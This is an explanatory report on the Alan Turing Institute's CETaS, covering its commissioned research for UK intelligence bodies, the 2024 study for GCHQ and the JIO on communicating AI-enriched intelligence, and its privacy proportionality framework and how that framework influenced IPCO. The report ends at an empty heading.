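# The Alan Turing Institute's CETaS and its work for the UK government and intelligence agencies

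## What CETaS is and who in government commissions its research

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a research centre inside the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. It opened in June 2022 and studies what AI and other new technologies mean for national security, defence and policing. Anyone can read its published reports, but their main audience is government officials, who sometimes commission them.

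Several government bodies recur in this work. The UK intelligence community consists of MI5, which handles domestic security, MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications and defends British networks. The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) uses the agencies' intelligence and other information to write assessments for the Prime Minister and the National Security Council. It is part of the Cabinet Office, as is the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy across departments. The Home Office is in charge of policing and counter-terrorism policy. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research for the Ministry of Defence.

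### From the 2015 partnership to the launch of CETaS

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) and a public funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, set up the Turing in 2015. That August, GCHQ's information security arm, CESG, announced in *GCHQ research partnership with The Alan Turing Institute* that GCHQ and the institute had agreed "in principle" to cooperate on training and research in data analysis. The plan covered methods for open access and commercial settings, which nominally excluded secret work. Howard Covington, the Turing's chairman, said in ITPro's *Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ embark on Big Data research* that CESG would also advise the institute on its data and information risk policies.

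In June 2017 the Alan Turing Institute announced a collaboration with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, with Dstl also taking part (Research Professional News, *Turing Institute announces defence and security partnership*, 2017). MI5 had also worked with the institute since 2017, but the two disclosed this only later, in a joint announcement covered by The Stack.

CETaS also has roots outside the Turing, in a study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. GCHQ commissioned the study to examine how the agencies might use AI, and Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020) describe it as "independent" in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*. They saw three broad uses: routine administration, cyber defence, and help for analysts who have more data than they can read. They doubted that software could usefully predict what an individual would do, and found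 no use in which AI could replace human judgement. They mainly asked for guidance written specifically for national security, because the general ethical principles available at the time gave little idea of what to do in practice.

All three authors later worked at or with CETaS. Alexander Babuta, then a research fellow at RUSI, joined the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as AI Futures Lead and later became director of CETaS. Ardi Janjeva, a RUSI research analyst in 2020, co-wrote CETaS's forecast for 2026. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at Northumbria University, co-wrote CETaS's January 2024 study of AI systems bought from outside suppliers.

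techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022) quotes Paul Killworth, the government's Deputy Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, who called CETaS "an innovative approach". Babuta and colleagues had quoted Killworth two years earlier on GCHQ's attitude to AI. One of the centre's first papers, on the use of publicly available information as intelligence, was produced jointly with RUSI. So GCHQ was already in the habit of asking outsiders about AI before CETaS existed, and some of the working relationships were also older than the centre. The host changed from RUSI, a charity funded by its members and by revenue from research, publications and conferences, to the Turing, which depends heavily on public money.

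### Which bodies have commissioned reports

Here, a commission means a request from a named body for CETaS to carry out a study, whether or not anyone has published the payment. Few such commissions are publicly known.

The clearest example of government commissioning CETaS research is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, April 2024), the result of a project "commissioned by the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) and GCHQ". A government press release, *Alan Turing Institute AI will be key to future national security decision-making*, confirms that the two bodies commissioned it jointly. GCHQ's 2020 commission predates CETaS and went to RUSI.

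**Dstl** has probably commissioned CETaS research too, though the evidence is weaker. CETaS reviewed the use of AI in wargaming, in which people play out a conflict under set rules to see what decisions they make. In *Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?*, Ellison and Shepherd (2025), two academics at the University of Lancashire, call that review "Dstl-funded". They are outsiders who mention the funding only in passing, and they don't give the terms of a commission.

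For **MI5** the public record shows a partnership with the Turing as a whole and names no CETaS report that the agency commissioned.

UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025) reports that CETaS urged the **Home Office** to fund a new unit inside the National Crime Agency. Lancaster University's catalogue lists the study, CETaS's *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), as a "Commissioned report". That label doesn't identify the client, and the main recommendation being addressed to the Home Office doesn't establish that the department commissioned the study.

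Likewise, neither the **Cabinet Office** nor its **National Security Secretariat** is publicly credited with commissioning these studies in its own name, although the JIO is part of the Cabinet Office. CETaS asked the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, to write guidance on the safe use of generative AI, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI*. Hughes and colleagues wanted the Secretariat to help run briefings for ministers and senior officials. Any body on this list may have commissioned work that has not been announced.

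### Two studies for the agencies with no known client

Two of the centre's reports deal directly with intelligence agencies' practical problems, but it is not publicly clear who, if anyone, asked for them.

The earlier one, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, came out in December 2022, with Anna Knack as lead author. It covers analysts' use of machine learning to sort large volumes of data and decide what to read first. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* gives the main findings but names no commissioner. Technical explanations of these systems tended to be mathematical, which suits a data scientist but does little to help an analyst decide whether to trust a result, or an oversight body judge whether it was used properly. Knack and her co-authors therefore recommended different explanations for different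 people. They also wanted developers to involve analysts in testing prototypes and to build the software into the tools analysts already used. Knack described the aim as keeping the user's trust at the "appropriate level", which implies that too much trust is as much a failure as too little.

The second study, by Rosamund Powell and Oswald in January 2024, examined AI systems that the agency has not built itself. *Assurance of third party AI systems for national security*, from techUK, explains that an agency that buys AI from a company may lose direct oversight of how it was made. Powell and Oswald proposed a framework for assurance, which means checking a system and communicating the results throughout its life. Under their definition, the checks must establish that the system does what its makers promise and nothing it should not do, fits the values of the organisation using it, and is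 lawful in the setting where it will run.

A follow-up two years later, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), drew on 15 interviews with officials and companies. It found that national security organisations still did most of their assurance in-house and bought outside tools only for specialised tasks. The agencies had adopted AI early, when there was hardly an assurance industry to buy from, and had the skills to check systems themselves. Defence organisations were further behind and relied more on contractors.

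### What does not count as a commission

Academics and government officials can contribute to CETaS research without commissioning it. Academics at Cardiff University helped write a CETaS-led report on protecting British AI research from hostile states (Cardiff University, *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research*, 2025), which makes Cardiff a partner in the work. Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow was senior research consultant on a 2023 study of privacy (University of Glasgow, *Prof Dame Muffy Calder co-authors report on privacy intrusion and national security*, 2023). Nearly everything CETaS publishes on national security relies on interviews with officials, but an interview does not mean that the official's department ordered the study.

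The Turing also runs defence and security programmes that are separate from CETaS. It set up the Defence Centre for AI Research with Dstl, and the centre's concerns include technical problems such as managing multiple sensors, according to ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research*. The Turing is also a partner in the government-backed Laboratory for AI Security Research. In 2021, more than a year before CETaS opened, GCHQ wrote in its paper on AI ethics, *Pioneering a New National Security*, that it was "sponsoring work through the Alan Turing Institute". None of these arrangements is evidence about who commissions CETaS reports.

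### Money, disclaimers and vetting

Little is known about how much government bodies pay for individual CETaS studies. Hughes and colleagues name GCHQ and the JIO as commissioners of their study but acknowledge support from the Turing's own Defence and Security Programme. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence are long-standing partners in that programme, so agency money may have reached the study through it.

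The Turing as a whole had an income of £48.97 million in the year to March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*. About three quarters came from government, with £24.16 million in grants and £12.94 million in contracts. Income from government contracts had been only £2.86 million four years earlier. These totals don't show how much of the growth came from security work, let alone from CETaS. UKRI, the main public research funder, did have security work in mind when it promised the institute more money. Its *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* describes the Turing as a "trusted partner" of the defence and security agencies.

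CETaS reports normally carry a disclaimer. According to the one in the 2024 report, the views are "those of the authors" and do not necessarily represent those of the Turing or any other organisation. RUSI used nearly the same wording in 2020. The disclaimer means that GCHQ, for example, does not have to defend a recommendation it dislikes. Readers cannot tell from it whether anyone outside the research team asked for changes.

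CETaS staff need to be people to whom the government is willing to give security clearance. In summer 2026 The Alan Turing Institute advertised for a CETaS research associate on a one-year contract at £45,000 to £50,000. Candidates had to be eligible for Security Check clearance, a standard level of government vetting. Before making an offer, the institute may pass a candidate's name, date of birth and home address to "HMG Defence and Security Partners", who run their own check. Many posts in the wider defence and national security programme need higher clearance, and the Turing's partners set restrictions on these posts that can rule out candidates because of their nationality, past nationalities, foreign connections or place of birth. Some of this is unavoidable if researchers are to talk to intelligence officers about their work, but it gives the government a say in who may do the research.

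The same advertisement has a new mission statement. At its launch, CETaS aimed to "inform UK security policy" through "evidence-based, interdisciplinary research", wording that Karner and colleagues still used in January 2026. By the summer, its mission was to "strengthen UK security through pioneering research and insights". Informing policy means helping officials understand a problem, even if they then decide to drop a programme, whereas the new mission commits CETaS to improving security itself. The two aims can coincide, and one advertisement is slim evidence of a change in how anyone works. But the new wording followed the Turing's agreement in August 2025, under government pressure, to "step up" its defence work (Times Higher Education, *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure*, 2025), and is consistent with it.

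### Four senses of independence

Both the government and CETaS call this research independent. The government called CETaS independent in its press release on the 2024 report, in the same sentence that names the two commissioners. Babuta, quoted in Government Transformation's *AI pivotal for national security decisions*, promised to keep supporting the intelligence community with "independent, evidence-based research". Whether they are right depends on whether "independent" refers to who chooses the question, who controls access to the evidence, who can change the text, or who pays. A study may be independent in one of these respects and not in another.

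CETaS has less freedom to choose its questions in commissioned studies, because the client picks at least the subject. Government also influences its other studies. A steering committee of policymakers and practitioners guides the focus of CETaS papers (Safe and Trusted AI, *Anna Gausen co-authors research paper by the Centre for Emerging Technologies*, 2024), and the team meets government and industry partners every quarter to discuss new technology (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, *CETaS Outlook*, 2026). This probably makes the research more useful, but it also makes CETaS less likely to pursue questions that no official wants asked.

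Access to evidence may be the tightest constraint of the four. Babuta and colleagues took most of their material from confidential interviews and focus groups, and warned that they could not always give a source for a finding. The 2024 report thanks "Claire and Ann", without surnames, for help in reaching research participants. One official whom Karner and colleagues interviewed thought AI assurance was "generally done well" in national security. That may well be true, but readers cannot check it, and a sceptic inside an agency might never have been put forward for interview.

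The 2020 study states, with unusual frankness, that some content was left out or "sanitised" "in consultation with project partners". It says this did not affect the overall findings, which readers cannot verify. The 2024 acknowledgements thank several people for comments on a draft, four of them by first name only, but there is no public sign that anyone had a veto.

Funding gets the most attention but may matter less than it seems. A research centre at Imperial College supported the paper by Karner and colleagues, so its funding was further removed from government than that of most papers. But it relied on the same sort of confidential interviews with officials as the commissioned studies, so its evidence was no easier to check.

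### The test for uptake

This report counts CETaS's advice as taken up only if a public document shows the body it advised doing what the researchers recommended. Officials are generous with praise, so a minister's welcome or a promise to consider the findings does not count.

The 2020 study comes close to passing but does not. GCHQ published its paper on AI ethics ten months after the study appeared, and Northumbria University's *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'* records that the paper drew on the RUSI research. GCHQ had plainly read the study and found it useful. But Babuta and colleagues had asked for guidance to govern how the agencies use AI, and a citation in a public paper does not show that such guidance exists.

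Current practice can also resemble what a report called for without having resulted from it. The national security bodies described by Karner and colleagues now use standard question sets before they deploy a model, along with model cards, which are short records of what a model is and how it performs. Powell and Oswald wanted broadly this kind of practice. However, the official who described it said the sector's assurance had developed over the previous five years, so some of it probably began before Powell and Oswald's report came out.

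Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the government has adopted CETaS's recommendations. Hughes and colleagues note that an unclassified report could not discuss how far the assessment bodies had got with AI. The public would not be able to tell whether the JIO had changed its internal rules after reading their report or ignored it.

The lack of a public announcement is stronger evidence that advice was not taken in some cases than in others, though. A new caveat in a classified assessment would leave no public trace. An AI crime taskforce at the National Crime Agency would need staff and a budget, and ministers would very likely want to announce it, so if years passed without any mention of one, it would be fair to conclude that the Home Office had not taken the advice.

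## The 2024 report for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation

CETaS published *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* in April 2024. GCHQ and the JIO had commissioned it to find out how analysts should tell ministers and senior officials that an assessment rests partly on AI. Usually, an agency collects the material, an analyst at the JIO or a similar body weighs it against everything else known about the subject, and a minister receives only the conclusions. AI may have helped with the collection or the analysis. Hughes and colleagues use "AI-enriched intelligence" to mean intelligence derived wholly or partly from machine learning, including large language models.

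British intelligence has got this kind of communication badly wrong before. In 2004 Lord Butler reviewed the intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. He found that several key judgements by the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who endorse the JIO's assessments, did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. The government responded by creating the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets standards for analysts.

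PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives analysts two standard ways of conveying uncertainty, both already in use when CETaS did its research. The Probability Yardstick ties words to ranges, so that "likely" means a chance of about 55 to 75 per cent. Analysts also use a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low to show how solid the basis for a judgement is. PHIA prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure would look too precise. AI complicates this because models often do produce figures, and the analyst has to work out how reliable a figure is before choosing a word.

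### Seven months of research

The research ran from June 2023 to January 2024. Hughes and colleagues reviewed the literature, consulted a few experts from universities and industry, and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. On 24 January 2024, they ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials from across government. The officials responded to a fictional case about election security, using outputs from an invented but technically plausible machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The researchers mainly wanted to see how much technical detail senior officials need before they will trust such a system with a serious decision.

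The report acknowledges that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were observing them. It also leaves out several subjects, including operational decisions, the use of AI to justify surveillance warrants, hostile tampering with AI systems, and AI-enriched intelligence from allies. The last is a large omission. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), almost every aspect of intelligence work relies on or benefits from international cooperation, so British analysts will often handle material that an ally's software has already sifted.

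The study has further limits that the report does not dwell on. The report describes no comparison group that received the same intelligence without AI, so its finding that officials scrutinised the AI material unusually closely depends on an impression of what is usual. The study also tested only one scenario and one kind of tool. Officials might react quite differently to a language model that summarises a hundred reports and leaves out the one that mattered than to a classifier that puts an item in the wrong category. The exercise is decent evidence of what made senior people uneasy in early 2024, but it cannot measure how common the unease was.

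### What the officials would trust

All the officials were uncomfortable with models that people cannot interpret. They wanted confirmation from other sources, open or secret, before relying on the output. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have started an investigation based on the classifier's output, but would not have taken drastic action on it alone.

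That seems a sensible limit, because a classifier learns which patterns occur together and is not built to establish causes. But the participants may not all have chosen it for that reason. Only a minority asked about things like how the developers had trained the model or how it had performed in the past. One participant, who admitted to knowing "so little about AI", did not feel confident enough to decide. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation, and the others dropped out of parts of it.

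This last observation takes up only a sentence or so of the report, but it may be the most worrying one there. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war stressed in 2016 that big decisions need a proper debate among people with different views. If half the people in a meeting can't follow the evidence, a decision may look collective when only two or three of them have made it.

The analysts and other officials the researchers interviewed were keener. They wanted AI to sort and summarise material, make better use of open sources, check the accuracy of past judgements, and argue against draft assessments. Some wanted forecasts. CETaS later took up the more ambitious uses with an American think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Their joint paper, *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), examines how far current systems can themselves assess geopolitical events.

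### From error rates to a single word

Hughes and colleagues propose a way to turn a model's technical statistics into something a minister can use. The analyst starts with a range of measures, such as the model's error rates and the source of its training data, then reduces these to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency. The analyst combines the two into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating helps the analyst choose a term from the Yardstick and write the confidence statement, which are all the minister sees.

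The method resembles how analysts already condense the reliability of human sources, but it loses information. A very accurate model with no track record and a mediocre one with a long record could receive similar ratings, though a minister might well want to treat them differently. To address this, the report proposes that analysts keep the main text plain and let readers ask for the technical detail.

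The report also argues that some uses of AI need no mention. If software merely helped to corroborate a source, telling the minister would add clutter and might lead the minister to give the tool too much weight. But the minister should know if an error by the software would invalidate the whole assessment. Research participants generally thought a bare statement that AI had played a part would usually be enough, since the analyst remains responsible for checking the AI's output. The senior officials in the exercise, however, had a decision to make and wanted to be told much more. People who write assessments and people who act on them may disagree about how much disclosure is enough, in which case somebody would have to set a rule.

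### The clients' part in the report

The heads of both commissioning bodies wrote the foreword. Anne Keast-Butler signed it as director of GCHQ and Madeleine Alessandri as chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee. The Joint Intelligence Organisation says its head also holds that chair. Keast-Butler and Alessandri call the report "welcome" and "groundbreaking", so they had evidently seen the findings before publication and were happy to put their names to them. The foreword is not evidence that they asked for changes, or of what they would have done with a report they disliked.

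One of the report's four authors, Amy Harland, was a visiting fellow at CETaS and a senior diplomat working on digital transformation at the Foreign Office, with a particular interest in AI adoption. Another, Richard Carter, ran a company specialising in human-machine teaming. The report discloses both roles in its author notes. Neither discredits the research, but readers should know that the Foreign Office uses these assessments and that Carter's company stands to gain if analysts work more closely with machines.

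Rupert Barrett-Taylor, the four readers without surnames and Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, commented on a draft. The authors also thank a "Sam" for insights throughout the project. Intelligence staff often appear in public without a surname (GCHQ's chief data scientist co-wrote a CETaS article as "Adam C"), so several of these people were probably serving officials. Such readers can catch mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they are also colleagues of the people who commissioned the work. Nobody has published the readers' comments or what the authors changed in response.

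In the report's first key finding, Hughes and colleagues argue that analysts who decline to use AI risk breaching PHIA's own requirement that assessments be comprehensive. This suited the clients, since the agencies were already committed to using more AI. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament reports that in 2023/24 a research programme serving all three intelligence agencies put money into the government's AI Taskforce, partly to speed up the adoption of AI in national security.

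In the body of the report, refusing to use AI is a breach only if AI can be shown to produce insights that other methods cannot. The executive summary, the part a busy official is most likely to read, omits this condition. The condition is also hard to meet. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) describes measuring the effect of AI on intelligence analysis as sometimes "a significant challenge". Analysts rarely learn what would have happened if they had acted differently, and the military has few people to spare for controlled tests.

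The report also found that the government had no formally agreed minimum technical standards for the AI systems it used, and no process for accrediting them, even though the agencies had detailed policies on AI. It concluded that relying solely on an uninterpretable system for a strategic decision would seriously strain the principles of rigour and transparency. Several participants thought analysts were not making full use of open sources. These specific criticisms suggest that the report was not designed only to please. However, GCHQ and the JIO had asked how to communicate AI-enriched intelligence, which assumed that it would be produced, so the study was unlikely to conclude that analysts should use less of it.

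### How the findings reached ministers

The 16 officials in the exercise were among the report's intended readers. Before it came out, they had found how hard it was to make decisions based on a model they did not understand, and this may have taught them more than a written summary could. Their names are not public, so there is no way to trace what they did with the experience.

The report came out on 23 April 2024 alongside a UK government announcement, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. In the announcement, Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, promised to "carefully consider" the findings. The government highlighted the recommendations on training and guidance, and said it had already begun this work with its Generative AI Framework. But the framework predates the report and gives civil servants general advice on using generative AI. The announcement does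 not mention the missing technical standards or the proposed accreditation programme, the recommendation most likely to need new money.

Dowden had little time to keep his promise, because Parliament was dissolved on 30 May, just over five weeks later, and his party lost the election in July. His promise is therefore a poor guide to what followed. The change of government doesn't excuse the JIO or PHIA, though, because their staff are officials and stayed in their jobs.

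### The six recommendations

No public document shows any of the six recommendations being carried out, so none meets the test for uptake.

The first recommendation was that PHIA should write guidance on conveying the uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence, with standard terms and a threshold for telling readers that AI had contributed. PHIA is part of the JIO, so one of the report's two clients could have done this itself. On 24 March 2025, eleven months after the report, PHIA published guidance on the Yardstick and confidence ratings, along with its Common Analytical Standards. Both documents cover this subject, but neither mentions AI. The Common Analytical Standards tell analysts to record any methods they use and add that they "may" refer to them in the finished product (PHIA, 2025). In effect, this leaves each analyst to decide when to disclose the use of AI, which the recommendation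 was meant to end.

This is the strongest evidence that the report's advice was not taken, at least publicly. PHIA had an obvious opportunity to act on it and did not. The standards were unchanged in November 2025, and no later public version is known. However, PHIA allows individual organisations to expand on its standards, so the JIO or Defence Intelligence could have an unpublished rule about AI.

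The second recommendation was that assessments stay readable for people without technical knowledge, with more detail about the AI system available on request, perhaps in an annex. Only people cleared to read assessments could say whether this happens. PHIA's standards call for clear key judgements at the front and an explanation of the analyst's confidence, but analysts were using the Yardstick and confidence ratings before CETaS started work.

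The third recommendation concerned the Intelligence Assessment Academy, which trains analysts. Hughes and colleagues wanted it to work out what AI training new and existing analysts needed, and then help develop it. The Joint Intelligence Organisation describes the Academy's role in general terms and names no course on AI, although it does refer to projects on "the impact of emerging technologies". The UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, updated in January 2025, gives more detail, setting out the skills analysts need at four levels. It requires the most expert analysts to look for ways to improve their methods with "emerging technologies" while limiting the risks, and it includes requirements on handling quantitative data. However, it never names AI or requires analysts to know basic AI concepts, such as what a training set is.

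Analysts can get AI training elsewhere. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) learning and development* brings together general courses, from introductory to advanced, for analysts across government. The courses have no stated link to the Academy or to CETaS's advice. The need for training may remain. Ellison argues in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) that many analysts still lack the understanding to judge what AI tools are doing, and that all analysts should have basic training in this. But Ellison draws on published literature, mostly from 2019 to 2024, and offers no evidence about what the Academy teaches.

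The JIO may also have been short of people to do this work. It had 116 staff in March 2024, having recruited 53 of the 76 people it wanted that year. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament records that crises in Ukraine and the Middle East had disrupted the JIO's organisational development. The committee's entry on the JIO does not mention AI or the CETaS report, but the year it covers ended about three weeks before the report came out.

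The fourth recommendation was to offer ministers, senior officials and their staff basic briefings on AI and on how organisations check AI systems. The civil service has chosen "AI in Action" as the theme of its shared training for 2026, so some of these people will have picked up the basics. Judging how far to trust an assessment that relies on AI is a separate skill from using AI at work, and no public programme is known to teach it.

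Hughes and colleagues also recommended that technical experts give short, optional briefings immediately before the most serious decisions. The JIO and the National Security Secretariat would organise them, drawing on the government's network of chief scientific advisers. This fifth recommendation responds to the exercise, where participants thought it essential to have an expert in the room. However, the people who most need an optional briefing may be the least likely to attend. Hughes and colleagues expected the briefings to become unnecessary as decision-makers grew used to AI. The public would probably not hear of the briefings if they took place.

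The sixth and most expensive was the accreditation programme. PHIA would help set minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and the recording of bias, and technical specialists from the agencies and the rest of government would do the testing. Each organisation would still judge whether a system suited a particular problem, but its method of judging would also need accreditation. The question sets and model cards that Karner and colleagues found in national security bodies in 2026 resemble these internal assessments, but they are not a common standard enforced from outside the organisation.

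The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes a 2024 policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*, that sets more detailed directives on responsible AI across the armed forces and the ministry. The policy presumably applies to the ministry's own intelligence analysts, but it covers the whole of defence and has no known connection to the CETaS report. The JIO and GCHQ are outside the ministry, and neither has announced an equivalent policy for the AI systems that support its own assessments.

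## Research on surveillance, privacy and public opinion

Intelligence agencies also have to decide how far software may search through personal data, much of it about people they don't suspect of anything. In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) gave officials a list of questions to help them decide. Two years later CETaS asked the public what it thought of such searches. The earlier study had some documented influence on official guidance, though one of its authors helped to bring that about.

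The Turing's Defence and Security Programme supported the 2023 study, whose acknowledgements list no agency as a client. Between September 2022 and January 2023, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 14 people, who all either came from government agencies or law enforcement or were lawyers outside government. The researchers preferred people who had worked with surveillance powers, and admit that academics and others without that experience were a smaller part of the sample.

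### What the law requires

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs interception, hacking by the state, and intelligence agencies' use of bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of records mostly about people of no intelligence interest. To keep and search such a dataset, an agency normally needs a warrant from a minister and the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, an independent judge. According to a court judgment that Anderson (2023) quotes in his *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, both must be satisfied that the search is necessary, for example for national security, and proportionate to its aim. They must also consider whether less intrusive means would do.

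The Act gives no formula for proportionality. In human rights cases, British courts ask four questions, set out in the 2013 Supreme Court case Bank Mellat v HM Treasury: whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. The CETaS framework is mainly meant to help with the last two.

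Software makes the fair balance harder to judge because it can affect a very large number of people slightly. In a 2020 case brought by a Mr Bridges over South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that a negligible effect on one person's privacy does not become weightier because other people experience it too, though Bridges won on other grounds. Critics reply that scanning everyone puts a whole population under surveillance, and that courts will never see this if they look at one complainant at a time.

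The lawyers in the CETaS study also disagreed about whether a machine intrudes less than a person does. One government lawyer thought it does, because at first no human is aware of the data. A law enforcement lawyer said "perhaps", but only for searches that a human would be allowed to make.

### The six factors, applied to an invented search

Suppose an agency lawfully holds the airline bookings of two million people, 20 of whom carry cash for a terrorist group, and wants software to pick out these couriers. If the software found 18 of them but wrongly flagged one in every thousand innocent travellers, it would flag about 2,000 people, and fewer than one in a hundred of them would be couriers.

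The first factor in the framework is the datasets, with separate questions about the data the agency will analyse, the data used to train the software, and the data used to test it. Officials consider how sensitive and detailed each dataset is, how many uninvolved people it contains, and whether a smaller set or made-up records would be enough. Travel bookings, for example, can be sensitive because they can reveal a pilgrimage or a trip abroad for surgery. If most of the couriers in the training data flew through one airport, the software may learn to flag people because they use that airport.

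The agency then has to say who will receive the results, whether they will feed automatically into another system, whether anyone will act on them without further evidence, and what happens after a mistake. An analyst can check the list discreetly, but if it goes straight to border police, they may stop 2,000 innocent people, perhaps mostly from one community.

The third factor is human inspection. The agency works out when a person will first look at the output, and whether it has enough people to inspect it properly. At half an hour a name, one analyst would need about six months to check this list. If the agency allowed only a week, the analyst could not properly check most of the names.

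Under tool design, officials look for biases in the software itself, and ask how often it needs retraining and whether users can change its thresholds. A stricter threshold might halve the list but miss a few couriers. Data management covers access, security and deletion. The agency might delete the details of people it has cleared within days, but keep the training data for years so it can retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

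The last factor, timelines and resources, includes the urgency and gravity of the threat. A warning of an attack this weekend could justify a long, error-prone list in a way that a routine inquiry into fundraising could not. CETaS's earlier study of analysts found that they fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, and that they tolerate more false alarms under pressure. This is understandable, but false alarms also harm innocent travellers.

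The agency would then have to consider a narrower search, covering only known members of the group and their contacts. If that would find the couriers just as well, the wide search fails the courts' third question, however good the software is. If the group recruits couriers with no known connection to it, the narrow search may find nobody, and officials must weigh finding 18 couriers against intruding on two million people's records. The framework doesn't settle this, so two officials could agree on every answer and still reach opposite conclusions.

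Janjeva and colleagues deliberately proposed a list of questions without a numerical score. Several of their interviewees feared that a score would create false confidence. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist and co-author, had once hoped to measure intrusion mathematically, but told Computer Weekly, in *Watching the watchers*, that she now doubts anyone ever will. Without a pass mark, however, officials can easily answer the questions in a way that supports a decision they have already made. The researchers acknowledge a similar danger in proportionality assessments generally, and hope that their questions will make officials challenge their own assumptions.

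### How the framework reached the oversight body

The main recommendation was that every organisation with powers under the Act should adopt the framework and find out whether it helped. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees how these organisations use their powers. Its Technology Advisory Panel, a small group of outside experts, advises the Commissioner and the judges.

In April 2025, 23 months after the CETaS report, the panel published its own list of questions for people who commission, build, test or oversee AI models, the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025). The panel cites the CETaS report in the aid and describes the aid as building on the framework. IPCO (2025) announced the aid on 17 April and added that CETaS experts had collaborated on it.

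The aid borrows some of its questions from Janjeva and colleagues. They had recommended that officials consider systems that intrude more while collecting training data in order to intrude less later, and the aid includes nearly the same question for people planning a model. They had also warned about automated systems feeding into one another over long periods, and the panel asks whether a model's results go into another model without human intervention. The panel rearranged the material into four stages of a model's life: concept, development, operation and use of the results. It also added questions, such as why a simpler program with fixed rules would not be suitable.

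The aid is not IPCO policy, and the Technology Advisory Panel stresses that it is not the legal test under the Act. Still, the panel reused the substance of the framework, which goes well beyond GCHQ's citation of the 2020 RUSI study. Under the test for uptake, this is a partial success, because the recommendation was aimed at the organisations that carry out surveillance, and no public document is known to show MI5, GCHQ or a police force working through either list.

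### The same people on both sides

Calder joined the panel in 2018 and was its chair both when CETaS published the framework and when the aid came out. IPCO's *TAP Members Register of Interest July 2025* records that she is a senior visiting fellow at CETaS. Daryl Burns, who spent much of his career at GCHQ, commented on a draft of the CETaS report and was on the panel by 2025.

The panel also influenced CETaS. Janjeva and colleagues say that the panel's earlier research informed their factors. The panel's *Proportionality Guidelines*, dated 24 November 2022, when CETaS was still interviewing, already covered sensitivity, uninvolved people, deletion, human inspection and urgency. They also included the question of whether intrusion adds up or multiplies as a search takes in more people. The CETaS framework includes this question in almost the same words, although CETaS's interviewees rarely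 or never raised the subject. CETaS's main addition was detail about AI, especially the separate questions on training and test data. The panel would probably have produced some guidance on AI without CETaS, but it might have been less detailed on those points.

The connection was public. The CETaS report gives Calder's IPCO role in its author notes, and the aid's footnote names her as an author of the framework. However, IPCO's announcement quotes her praising the aid and identifies her only as the panel's chair, without mentioning that she co-wrote the work behind it.

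The framework probably got this far mainly because the two bodies shared people. Calder knew what the judges needed and could offer it to them. But when the panel built on the framework, she was partly building on her own work, so the panel's adoption of it is weak evidence that anyone else had compared it with the alternatives. One check was that the Commissioner decides which of the panel's papers to publish, according to IPCO's page *Technology Advisory Panel*. A stronger check would be a published trial in which people unconnected with either body tested whether the framework's questions changed any decisions.

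The overlap also affects whose objections get heard. The panel invited two campaign groups, Privacy International and the Open Rights Group, to an early workshop on measuring intrusion, but the CETaS report does not mention consulting either. Computer Weekly notes that three of the panel's six members come from the defence industry or the intelligence services, and that some wonder whether the panel is too trusting of the agencies.

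### A footnote in an official review

Lord Anderson, a barrister whom the government had asked to review proposed changes to the Act, cited the CETaS report in June 2023. He did so in a footnote to a sentence praising the agencies' work on the ethics of AI, although outside researchers had written the report. Anderson had submitted his text on 17 April, before CETaS published, so the report is very unlikely to have shaped his recommendations. He may have learned of it through John Davies, one of the two people who assisted him, who belonged to the Technology Advisory Panel. The Home Office had published its own review of the Act in February, too early to cite the report.

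### What the public would accept

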